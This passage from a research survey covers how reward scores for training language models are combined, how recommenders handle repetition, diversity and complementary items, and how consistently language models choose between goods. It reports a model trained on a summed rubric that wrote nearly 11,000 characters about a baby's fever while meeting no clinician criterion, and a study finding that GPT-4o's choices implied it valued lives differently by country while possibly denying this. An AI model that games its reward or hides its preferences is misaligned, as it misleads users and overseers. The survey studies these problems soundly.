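| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half, because meeting an easy criterion added as much reward as meeting a hard one. The researchers tested this explanation by editing the untrained model's responses. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the clinicians' criteria.

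Grouping criteria makes them complements. If a group earns points only when the response meets every criterion, and each is met independently, the value of meeting one is proportional to the probability of meeting all the others. In a group of three, meeting the third criterion earns 81% of the group's points on average if the other two are each met 90% of the time, but only 1% if they are each met 10% of the time. A failure clause voids the whole group if the response does something specified, such as delaying urgent care.

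All-or-nothing rules weren't essential, since a version that gave partial credit within each group reached 36.3 on appropriateness. Putting every criterion into a single group made learning harder. In about two thirds of the sets of attempts, every attempt got the same reward, which gave the model nothing to learn from.

With all of these rewards, appropriateness stayed below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' points are still added together, so longer responses still get higher rewards. An AI judge, rather than clinicians, scored appropriateness using the clinicians' criteria.

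Adding scores together is not always harmful. In creative and other writing tasks, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them recovered 7.5.

#### Vetoes and saturated criteria

A veto is a simpler way to stop easy criteria from making up for a serious failure. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a series of pass/fail checks, so one failed check makes the reward zero. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives partial credit for most criteria but removes that credit if the response falls into a listed pitfall. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

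*Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight from criteria that the model already meets to those with more room for improvement. It also proves that score differences between responses can't show how close a criterion is to being fully met, because adding the same amount to every response's score leaves the differences unchanged. The method therefore needs absolute scores from the judge.

Another approach treats the criteria as evidence about quality instead of as things people value separately. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from their pattern of right and wrong answers. Models trained with this reward scored 1.7 points higher overall than those given standard training, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science. The approach assumes that all the criteria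 reflect one underlying quality. That is plausible for several signs of a sound diagnosis, but less so for helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Harmlessness matters more for a question about escaping from jail than for one about hot dogs. Some reward models therefore choose their weights after reading the prompt. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes a reward model for Turkish legal text, uses

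score = Σ αᵢ(prompt) · rᵢ(response),

where the r's are scores for five qualities and the α's are weights that add up to 1. The developers first train the model to score each quality, then use comparisons between responses to learn the weights. *Pragma-VL* (2026) uses a similar design to weigh helpfulness against safety in models that handle images.

*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) combines several expert models and proves that varying the mixture by prompt can achieve combinations of rewards that no fixed mixture can.

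For any one prompt, though, the score is still a weighted sum. The weights can depend on whether the user asked about escaping from jail, but not on whether the response recommends destroying the building. In the earlier example with scores of 9 and 0, 0 and 9, and 4 and 4, the balanced response would not get the highest score under any prompt-dependent weights.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the weights as the model writes. It estimates how the text will score on each objective and puts most of the weight on the objective with the lowest estimate. This is close to treating the objectives as perfect complements, like left and right shoes, where the lowest score determines the overall value. The method raised the worst score by more than equal weights did, even when the objectives didn't conflict.

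### How the remedies differ

The remedies differ most in how they treat a response that is harmful but very helpful. The table repeats the two responses to the prisoner's question and adds a third, which is as harmful as the first but much more helpful. Each column heading gives the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

| Rule | 4 and −2 | 1 and 1 | 10 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 | 2 | 8 |
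| Inada transformation of harmlessness | 0 | 1.69 | 6 |
| Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for a risky prompt | −0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Lower of the two scores | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Equal weights, with a veto if harmlessness is negative | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Inada transformation and the prompt-dependent weights make harm harder to offset, but enough helpfulness can still do it. Under the last two rules, no amount of helpfulness can offset harm. A veto needs scores that never go below zero, because otherwise setting a bad total to zero could raise it. Rubric scores usually meet this requirement.

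The table leaves out constraints and adaptive weights because they depend on a model's average scores. A constraint on an average can allow a harmful response. If nine responses score 2 for harmlessness and a tenth scores −8, the average is 1, which satisfies a constraint that the average must be positive. To rule out the tenth response, a developer needs a rule that applies to each response. Averages make more sense for qualities such as length, where a few long responses do little damage.

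A strict rule, such as a veto, also depends more on the accuracy of a single score. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 5% of good responses, a veto removes their whole reward, while a weighted sum deducts only that criterion's points. With ten such vetoes whose errors are independent, about 40% of good responses would get no reward.

### The case for a fixed sum

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, calls the weighted sum the simplest option but warns that helpfulness can outweigh safety. It suggests starting with weights of 2 for safety, 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format. With two rewards, the only setting to choose is the ratio between their weights. Applying the Inada transformation to both would add six more, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that their results were sensitive to the settings they chose.

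Developers can also change the weights and see the effects. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a user asks for sexually explicit content. A model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refuses. A model trained with a weight of 0.5 also declines to write the explicit version, but offers a romantic scene instead. A sum also shows how much each criterion contributed to a score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that these contributions are harder to trace when a judge combines the criteria itself.

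That transparency is only partial, because equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge's scores differ between responses that meet a criterion and those that don't. If the gap is 20 points for one criterion and 5 for another, the first counts four times as much in an equally weighted sum.

Rescaling every criterion to the same gap, using the true labels, lowered the share of response groups that the judge's scores ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. This was partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Capping how much any one criterion could separate two responses worked better.

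Weights learned from people can be hard to interpret too. *REMOR* (2025), a system that writes peer reviews, used human preferences to estimate how much each aspect of a review matters. Some of the weights were negative, so its developers, who considered this implausible, required all weights to be positive. A negative weight could be noise, but it could also reflect an interaction, as with the driver who seemed to like or dislike speed depending on the traffic.

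A fixed sum is easiest to defend when the rewards rise and fall together, or when a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Developers who use a fixed sum can still track each reward separately during training. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the total did not reveal the collapse in accuracy, but a chart of accuracy alone would have shown it within five steps.

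## How do recommender systems deal with items that repeat, replace or complete one another?

Many recommenders start by scoring each item separately. Instagram's main feed, for example, scores each post by a weighted sum of predictions about how the viewer will engage with it, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (2026). Such predictions can take the viewer's history into account, but a system that just shows the highest-scoring items ignores how the items on a page affect one another. Designers have found workable corrections for repetition and near-duplicates, but complements have proved harder to handle.

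### Items that wear out and recover

Someone may love a song, tire of it by the fifth play and enjoy it again a week later. The usual model of repeated recommendation is the multi-armed bandit, in which a system repeatedly picks one option and learns its reward by trying it. The standard version can't represent these changes in enjoyment because it assumes that each option's average reward stays the same.

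Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let the reward fall each time the system shows an item and recover while the item rests. They use "satiation" for the decline, not for the point at which more does harm. Leaving out random noise, each item has a satiation level s that follows

s(now) = γ·(s(before) + u(before)),

where u is 1 if the system showed the item in the previous round and 0 if it didn't. The item's current appeal is

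b − λ·s(now).

Here b is the appeal of a fresh item, λ is how strongly satiation lowers it, and γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next round (again a new use of the letter). With b = 5, λ = 2 and γ = 0.5, an item that the system shows three times, rests twice and shows again goes through these values:

| Round | Action | Satiation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown | 0 | 5 |
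| 2 | Shown | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | Shown | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Rested | 0.875 | 3.25 |
| 5 | Rested | 0.44 | 4.13 |
| 6 | Shown | 0.22 | 4.56 |

If the system showed the item every time, its appeal would level off at 3. With λ = 6 instead, the first four showings in a row would be worth 5, 2, 0.5 and −0.25, so the fourth would be worse than showing nothing. Unlike Bhat's models of household spending, this model can therefore represent a fifth coffee that does harm.

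Like the count of cups in the earlier tea example, the satiation level adds the relevant history to the state, but as one number per item.

### When a system has to plan ahead

The simplest policy, called greedy, always shows the item with the highest current appeal. Leqi and colleagues proved that this is optimal when every item has the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise. In that case, the greedy policy shows each item in turn and then starts again, so it produces variety without being designed to. It is also optimal if nothing carries over between rounds.

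When items differ, the greedy policy can show a good item too soon. In a version of the paper's counterexample with three rounds and two items, item A has a fresh appeal of 4 and item B has a fresh appeal of 4.75, with λ = 1 for both and γ = 0.5 for B.

- The greedy policy shows B for 4.75, then B again for 4.25. In the third round both items are worth 4, so it gets 13 in total.
- Showing B, then A, then B gives 4.75 + 4 + 4.5 = 13.25, because B has had a round to recover.

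The greedy policy loses little here, but it can lose much more if recovery is sudden. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) describes an item that is worth 1 after a single round of rest but almost nothing, say 0.01, if repeated. The only alternative is always worth 0. The greedy policy keeps repeating the item and collects 1.99 over 100 rounds, while alternating would collect 50. The paper also cites an earlier result by Kleinberg and Immorlica that the greedy policy gets at least half of the best possible total when recovery has diminishing returns, meaning that each further round of rest restores less than the one before.

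Finding the best schedule in their model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a repeating schedule can come close. With five items whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a 100-round cycle whose average reward per round is within 0.07 of the best possible. Finding the best cycle is also NP-hard, so in practice a system would have to use a good cycle rather than the best one.

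For rebounding bandits, Leqi and colleagues suggest planning a block of rounds at a time. In the example with λ = 2 and γ = 0.5, their bound limits the loss compared with perfect planning to 4 points per block, or 0.2 per round with blocks of 20 rounds.

A system also has to learn each item's γ and λ. Leqi and colleagues' method estimates them by showing each item repeatedly and measuring how its appeal falls, so users get bored while the system is learning how to prevent boredom.

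Another gap in the model is that an item's satiation depends only on its own history, so watching ten basketball videos would not make a different basketball video any less appealing. *Fatigue-aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models* (2020) groups items into types and multiplies each item's appeal by a discount that depends on how many of its type came earlier in the sequence, which makes items of the same type substitutes. If the discounts are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, three videos of the same type that would each be worth 5 alone are worth 5, 4 and 3 in sequence.

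In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) let an item's appeal depend on the user's past choices among all items, which also allows for complements. But for their broadest guarantees, they assume that people generally like an item more the more often they have chosen it. This assumption fits a growing taste for jazz better than repeated plays of the same song, which people may tire of.

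### Do people's preferences shift as they consume?

Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested the standard assumption on 316 crowdworkers. Each read 50 comics from five series and rated every comic from 1 to 9. The researchers chose comics because they are quick to read and few people have strong views about them.

In the main comparison, 78 of these people read the comics in one of two fixed orders. In the cycled order, participants rotated through the five series. In the repeated order, they read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if enjoyment of a series doesn't depend on what came before, its average rating should be the same in both groups.

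The table shows how much higher the average rating was in the cycled order. Heavy readers are those who said they read comics daily.

| Series | Everyone | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.29 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gags | +0.13 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Politics (conservative) | +0.45 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.65 | +0.55 |
| Politics (liberal) | +0.57 | −0.66 | +1.48 |

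Across all participants, the differences were statistically significant for the family series and both political ones. Averaged over all 50 comics, ratings were about 0.3 points higher in the cycled order. Participants couldn't skip any comics, so something about the order itself changed their enjoyment, rather than variety making it easier to find a comic they liked.

The evidence for the split between heavy and light readers is weaker. The comparison included only 33 heavy readers, 17 in one order and 16 in the other. A few generous raters in the second group would have raised its scores for all five series, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The researchers also calculated their confidence intervals as if each person's ratings were independent of each other, so the intervals are probably too narrow. If the split is real, a recommender that learned one satiation rate for everyone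 would be wrong for both groups, and for the office series it would find almost no effect.

### Fatigue on live platforms

*Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a much larger group, tens of millions of users of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. As people watched more videos from one category, they properly watched the next one from that category less often, and eventually less often than other videos shown nearby.

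Categories are a crude measure of similarity, since a video of a panda eating bamboo can share a category with one about renting pandas to British zoos. Li and colleagues' model instead compares a candidate video with each of the user's recent ones along several learned interests. It uses these similarities to predict the user's fatigue and subtracts a function of that prediction from the video's score.

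Users don't label when they tire of something, so the researchers created artificial training examples. They replaced some videos in a user's recent history with copies of the candidate video, then trained the model to predict more fatigue for the altered history than for the real one. On public Kuaishou data, leaving this step out reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the model. The step mattered less on data from Taobao, a shopping site where people often return to the same product page several times before they decide.

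In a seven-day test on millions of Kuaishou users, the fatigue model increased time in the app by 0.30%, videos played by 0.47% and the number of categories watched by 0.41%, compared with a strong existing model. The two models also differ in ways unrelated to fatigue, which may explain some of these gains. But the fatigue model did raise viewing rates among people who had already watched many similar videos, which is where it should help. A week of viewing time doesn't show whether people were more satisfied.

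Instagram recently tested a form of rotation among users' interests. Users can describe their interests in their own words, and the system finds matching videos. *CLEAR* (2026) reports a seven-day experiment in which the system reserved room for new interests, then gave the remaining slots to the interests it had shown least recently, rather than choosing at random. The share of a user's interests that received at least one video watched for three seconds or more rose by 8.3%. Rotation may not explain the whole gain, because the experiment also removed an age limit on interests and added a threshold for recent views. Spreading videos across interests can also raise this measure even if people don't enjoy the result more.

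### Can there be too much novelty?

Users can also become satiated with variety. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define the saturation point as the level of novelty beyond which more no longer helps a user. They looked for it in two standard datasets, one of past film ratings and one of past music listening. For each of four recommendation methods, they sorted the recommended lists by how evenly each covered different kinds of content, then checked how often a list contained the item the user chose next.

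On the music data, the hit rate of one common method fell steadily as the lists became more varied, while that of another rose and then levelled off. Users with short histories seemed to reach their limit sooner.

These results are weak evidence about how much novelty people want. No one in the study saw the recommendations, and people in the old data couldn't choose an unfamiliar song if nobody had offered it to them. Ayiku and colleagues also relied on whatever differences in novelty arose between the methods' recommendations, rather than varying novelty directly.

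Their test for individual users has another problem. It marks a user's limit at the first step where the hit rate fails to rise. If the rates are mostly noise, only one user in 24 will show a rise at every step across four levels of novelty, so nearly everyone will appear to have reached their limit. Users with short histories have noisier rates, which could explain why they appeared to reach their limit first. A live experiment that randomly varied the amount of novelty for each person would avoid both problems.

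### Why the three best items can make a poor page

Even a well-timed recommendation can waste space on a slate, the set of items a recommender shows at one time, if a near-identical item is already there. Suppose a viewer wants one film for the evening. Three comedies each have a 50% chance of appealing to them, a documentary has a 30% chance and a thriller has a 25% chance. The comedies are so alike that the viewer will like all of them or none, while their opinions of the documentary and the thriller are independent of each other and of their opinion of the comedies.

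| Slate | Sum of scores | Chance of at least one appealing film |
|---|---|---|
| Three comedies | 1.50 | 50% |
| Comedy, documentary, thriller | 1.05 | 74% |

The three comedies have the highest sum, although the second and third add nothing. If utility is the chance of finding something to watch, Γ for two comedies is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5. Γ for a comedy and the documentary is −0.15, which is also negative because the viewer will watch only one film. If tastes for each comedy were independent, the three comedies would be the best slate, with an 87.5% chance of success.

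The chance of at least one appealing film is a submodular function, which means that an item never adds more as the set grows. Prajapat and colleagues used the same kind of function for planning. A system can build a good slate for such a function by repeatedly adding whichever item helps most. Here it would start with a comedy. The documentary then adds 15 percentage points, the thriller 12.5 and another comedy none, so the system picks the documentary and then the thriller. When extra items never reduce the total, a theorem guarantees that this method gets at least 63% of the best possible value.

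### Determinantal point processes

The film example needs to know which items appeal to the same people. A determinantal point process (DPP) uses a measure of similarity instead. It gives each possible set a probability proportional to a determinant, a number calculated from a table that has the items' quality on its diagonal and their similarity elsewhere. In a widely used version, which *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) traces to Kulesza and Taskar, a table for two items with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s is

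| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | q₁² | q₁·q₂·s |
| Item 2 | q₁·q₂·s | q₂² |

The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

q₁²·q₂² − (q₁·q₂·s)² = q₁²·q₂²·(1 − s²).

In a determinantal point process, two near-identical videos of quality 3 with a similarity of 0.95 have a determinant of 81 × 0.0975, or about 7.9. Replacing one of them with a different video of quality 2 and similarity 0.1 gives 36 × 0.99, or about 35.6. The second pair is about 4.5 times as likely to be picked, despite its lower total quality. Exact duplicates have a similarity of 1 and a determinant of zero, so the process never picks both.

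If we treat the logarithm of the determinant as the utility of a set, the qualities cancel out of Γ and leave ln(1 − s²), which is about −2.3 for the near-duplicates and −0.01 for the varied pair. Because this value can never be positive, a standard DPP can represent two items as substitutes or as independent, but never as complements. The restriction comes from using the same number in both off-diagonal cells. If those two numbers had opposite signs, subtracting their product would increase the determinant.

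Finding the most probable set exactly is NP-hard, so large systems commonly add items one at a time, as *PaletteID* (2026) notes.

### What happened when platforms used them

YouTube was an early large user of determinantal point processes (DPPs). *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) describes adding a DPP to rearrange the site's recommendations, and reports substantial increases in short- and long-term engagement.

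Pinterest, an app for collecting images and ideas, began using a determinantal point process (DPP) in its home feed in 2021, according to an April 2026 post by He, He and colleagues on the company's engineering blog. When Pinterest removed the feed's diversity component as a test, people saved more items on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer than before. In a separate test, removing the DPP cut a measure of time spent by over 2% after the first week.

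Timing matters for any system that learns from behaviour, because a one-day experiment would have made diversity look harmful. He and colleagues also point out that a repetitive feed changes the data, since people can only engage with what they see. A model trained on those clicks would recommend even more of the same.

In early 2025 Pinterest replaced the DPP with sliding spectrum decomposition (SSD). This method breaks the similarities among nearby items into underlying themes, tracks how much exposure each theme has had, and lowers the scores of items whose themes have already had a lot. SSD needs less computation, which let the team compare items by image and text as well as by category. Pinterest also uses it to space out lower-quality content, with a penalty that shrinks as two such items get farther apart.

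Some services diversify recommendations for reasons other than engagement. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, studied the method for pass Culture, a French service that aims to broaden the range of culture its users take part in. What a user already clicks on is a poor measure of success for that goal. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* notes that researchers have no agreed measure of the balance between quality and diversity.

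### Diversity without a taste for variety

A varied page of recommendations can do better than a less varied one even when users don't value variety for its own sake. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a model in which a user wants exactly one type of item, the system doesn't know which, and the user consumes only the best few items on the list.

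In their example, a viewer wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Films of the right type have random values that follow an exponential distribution, and films of the other type are worth nothing. With an average value of 1, the best of n films of the right type is worth

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

on average, so the nth film adds only 1/n. For a list of ten films, this gives:

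| Romances | Action films | Expected value if the viewer watches all ten | Expected value if the viewer watches only the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 2.35 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.28 |

If the viewer will watch only one film, an eighth romance would add 0.7/8, or about 0.09, to the list's expected value, while the third action film adds 0.3/3, or 0.1. The best list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action films, matching the 70% and 30% chances that the viewer wants each genre.

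Utility here is additive across film types, with diminishing returns within each type, as in the earlier problem of splitting ten units between two goods. A system that scores films separately and adds the scores ignores these diminishing returns, so it fills the list with romances.

Peng and colleagues proved that, for long lists from which people consume only a few items, the best amount of variety depends on how the values of individual films are spread. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the list should be about 60% romance and 40% action. If a few films are worth far more than the rest, another romance could always be a masterpiece, and under one such distribution the list should be about 84% romance.

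A recommender should sometimes give more space to the type of item that is less likely to satisfy the people who want it. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to want a romance or an action film, but each romance has a 50% chance of satisfying a viewer who wants one and each action film has only a 10% chance. A long list should then be about 87% action films, because a few romances are enough for the viewer to find a good one. Peng and colleagues compare this to shops that give ice cream far more space than milk, although more customers buy milk.

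The model is deliberately simple and isn't meant to show that people lack a taste for variety. People in the comics experiment had to read everything, so limited consumption couldn't have caused the preference for the cycled order. But when varied pages do better on a platform, that result alone doesn't show whether users like variety or just want one good item. The difference affects what the platform should do when someone plans to watch the whole list.

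### Learning which products go together

None of these methods would suggest a sleeping bag to someone who has just chosen a tent, and some could separate items that go together. Pinterest's measure of similarity, for example, is based partly on which items the same people engage with. If people often save a sofa and a matching lamp together, the system may treat them as similar and so may keep them apart.

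Shops usually look for complements with a product graph, a network whose links record relationships between products. When customers view two products together, that suggests the products are substitutes, since someone who looks at two tents is probably comparing them. Buying products together suggests they are complements, as when someone buys a tent and a groundsheet and probably means to use both. In 2015 Julian McAuley, Rahul Pandey and Jure Leskovec used Amazon's records to build such links and trained a model to predict them from the text of product reviews. A model like this can suggest links for a new product before many people have bought it.

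Raw counts of joint purchases mostly pick out popular items. If 20% of all shoppers and 22% of tent buyers buy batteries, batteries will rank high among tent buyers' purchases, even though tent buyers are only slightly more likely than shoppers overall to buy them. If 0.5% of all shoppers and 15% of tent buyers buy a groundsheet, that is a much better sign of a complement. The share among tent buyers divided by the share among all shoppers is 1.1 for the batteries and 30 for the groundsheet.

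Even after this correction, the links can be wrong in several ways.

- People buy substitutes together when they want a choice, such as two flavours of yoghurt.
- They may buy complements years apart, as with a printer and its tenth ink cartridge, so a graph built from single orders will miss the link.
- A recommendation can create the link that it is supposed to reflect. If a shop displays a torch next to every tent, more people will buy both.
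- The same customers may simply like both products, the problem of shared taste that Gentzkow faced with newspapers and SHOPPER with groceries.

Models that predict links between items can also look more accurate than they would be in use. A common test mixes equal numbers of linked pairs and random unlinked ones. Most random pairs, such as a tent and a bottle of shampoo, are easy to rule out. In a real catalogue, very few pairs are linked. If a model is right about 95% of both kinds of pair, and one pair in 1,000 is linked, only about 2% of the links it predicts will be correct. A shop can improve on this by considering only likely candidates, but the test accuracy doesn't measure how much this helps.

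A high score on such a test also shows only that the model can reproduce the graph, not that the linked products are complements.

### Recommending what someone has already bought

Many shoppers have bought a washing machine and then seen advertisements for washing machines for weeks. This can easily happen when a system adds up signs of interest. Suppose each product view adds 0.1 to a customer's interest score for washing machines and a purchase adds 1. If someone views 12 machines and then buys one, the purchase raises their score from 1.2 to 2.2, even though they now have almost no use for another machine.

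Buying a washing machine should lower the value of other washing machines and raise the value of things that go with one, such as detergent. The order of purchases also matters, because someone who buys a printer needs ink, but someone who buys ink almost certainly has a printer already. A product graph with undirected links treats the two cases alike and may suggest a printer to everyone who buys ink.

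How soon people want to buy something again also differs between products. The rebounding bandits equation could describe this if a purchase raised satiation and each round were a day. Satiation might halve in a week for coffee beans (γ = 0.906) and in five years for a washing machine (γ = 0.9996). A system that used the same γ for every product would either stop recommending coffee for years after a purchase or recommend a second washing machine within two weeks.

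A shop can estimate these intervals from repeat purchases if it has enough of them. But if a customer bought the machine somewhere else, the shop has only a record of 12 views and no purchase. Li and colleagues suggest that fatigue on shopping sites sets in when a person's intention changes. Seeing a product repeatedly helps people while they are still choosing but annoys them afterwards.

Someone who has just bought a washing machine could be more likely than the average shopper to buy another, because they may be a landlord with several flats or may be about to return a faulty machine. A model that predicts purchases would then correctly give them a higher score for washing machines. But when the shop is choosing what to show that person, the useful comparison is between another washing machine and its other products, such as detergent.

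An item can also lose its value because something newer has replaced it. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes two filters, one for superseded items and one for items that have gone stale with time. Over two months, people with the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer recommendations than people without them, and their positive engagement was 0.26% higher. The designers had ruled out stricter filtering, which would have removed more stale items but reduced engagement.

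These filters check whether an item is out of date, but not whether a particular person still needs it. People could say directly that they no longer want something. Instagram lets them suppress an interest, and *CLEAR* describes an experiment that also demotes ordinary recommendations similar to a suppressed interest. The experiment measures how many suppressed interests still appear in people's recommendations, so it tests whether the system follows the request, which clicks and viewing time would not show.

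## Do language models choose sensibly between goods on a person's behalf?

Some AI assistants now buy products instead of only recommending them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can make purchases through any account a user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. OpenAI's tests of such agents include ordering groceries. Doing that well requires recognising that pasta makes a jar of sauce more useful and that a second carton of milk may go sour, and judging how many yoghurts are enough.

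Some researchers ask a language model which options it prefers, while others ask it to predict what a particular person would choose. An assistant needs to be able to predict a person's choices, but much of the evidence is about the model's own preferences.

### The budget test

In a budget experiment, a chooser repeatedly divides a fixed sum between goods while the prices change. Researchers then check whether any single utility function could explain all the choices. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a day on coffee and cake:

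| Day | Price of a coffee | Price of a cake | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 cakes |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 cakes |

On Monday, Tuesday's bundle would have cost $8, so the shopper could have bought it and two extra coffees. Choosing Monday's bundle instead implies that it is better than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday the shopper could have bought Monday's bundle and two extra cakes, so choosing Tuesday's bundle implies the opposite. No utility function in which more is better can explain both choices.

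The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that involve a longer chain of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if such a utility function explains them. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is a common measure of how close choices come to satisfying GARP, with a score of 1 for consistent choices. The shopper scores 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we count a bundle as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of the budget.

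Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using tests like this to evaluate and train language models, since the tests need no human labels. But Andrews stresses that a model can pass while pursuing a terrible objective. For example, a chooser passes if it always spends everything on the cheaper good, which suits two brands of tea, and it also passes if it always buys equal amounts of both, which suits left and right shoes. An assistant that applied the first rule to shoes would buy only left shoes whenever they were cheaper, and it would still get a perfect score.

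### GPT-3.5 and later models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the test to GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI was using in ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as a human decision maker and find the solutions it liked most. Each run had 25 rounds, and in each round the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. They did 100 runs for each of four pairs of goods and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

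The table shows average CCEI scores. In the last two columns, the researchers either reworded the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", or offered a list of 11 bundles to choose from.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, list of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
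| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, and the test was demanding enough that 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed it. Rewording the prices made the model much less consistent, even though it didn't change what anyone could afford. People's scores also fell, but by less.

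Chen and colleagues also estimated how readily each chooser swapped one good for the other, on a scale where 1 means perfect substitutes and very negative numbers mean near-perfect complements. For the four pairs in the table, the estimates for people were 0.34, 0.98, 0.33 and 0.39. People treated only money today and money in a month as almost perfect substitutes. The estimates for GPT-3.5 were 0.49, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.49, so it treated every pair almost alike.

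A chooser could produce those numbers with a simple rule: split the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, the chooser spends about 67 points on meat and 33 on tomatoes. This rule passes the consistency test and gives an estimate of exactly 0.5, whatever the goods are. GPT-3.5 may not have followed it, but its high scores are no evidence that it considered how the goods go together.

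Telling the model to act as a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate did not change its consistency or its estimated preferences, although both varied between groups of real people. Chen and colleagues find this partly reassuring because it suggests the model made equally good decisions for everyone. It would be a fault in an assistant, though, because people of different ages and incomes want different groceries.

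Later work has found similar weaknesses. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen, which found that giving models a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made them substantially less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested several models on investment choices and found that they traded risk against return much as textbook investors do, but also responded to features of the question that had no economic meaning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

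Tests with only two goods also cannot detect complements, as defined by compensated price changes, because a chooser who buys less of one good must buy more of the other to stay as well off. Testing whether a model treats sugar and tea as complements requires at least a third good.

### Exchange rates depend on the assumed curve

Other studies use a model's choices to estimate how much of one good it would give up for another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this for goods that included human lives. It fitted a logarithmic curve to each good,

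u(N) = a·ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and then worked out which quantities of two goods had equal utility. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan, although the model may deny such preferences when someone asks directly.

The size of these rates depends on the curve. Suppose a model's choices give these scores for goods X and Y:

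| Quantity | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 4 | 5 |

Logarithmic curves and straight lines both fit all four scores exactly. The logarithmic curves make each unit of Y worth about 3.2 units of X at any quantity, while the straight lines make 10 units of Y worth 55 of X (5.5 each) and 50 units of Y worth 95 of X (1.9 each). Asking about intermediate quantities would help distinguish the two, since the logarithmic curve gives 50 units of X a score of 3.4 and the straight line gives 2.9.

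Even with logarithmic curves, the rate between two goods is constant only if both have the same a. If a is twice as large for Y as for X, and one unit of each is worth the same, then 10 units of Y are worth 100 of X, and 100 units of Y are worth 10,000 of X. A published rate may therefore hold at only one quantity.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes linear utility. The language models it studies choose between outcomes that differ in material tokens, environmental units and inequality of payoffs. Under linear utility, the exchange rate between two of these is the ratio of their weights, however much of each there is. The rate becomes very large when the weight on tokens is close to zero, which is one reason the study reports medians instead of averages.

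### Knowing when to stop

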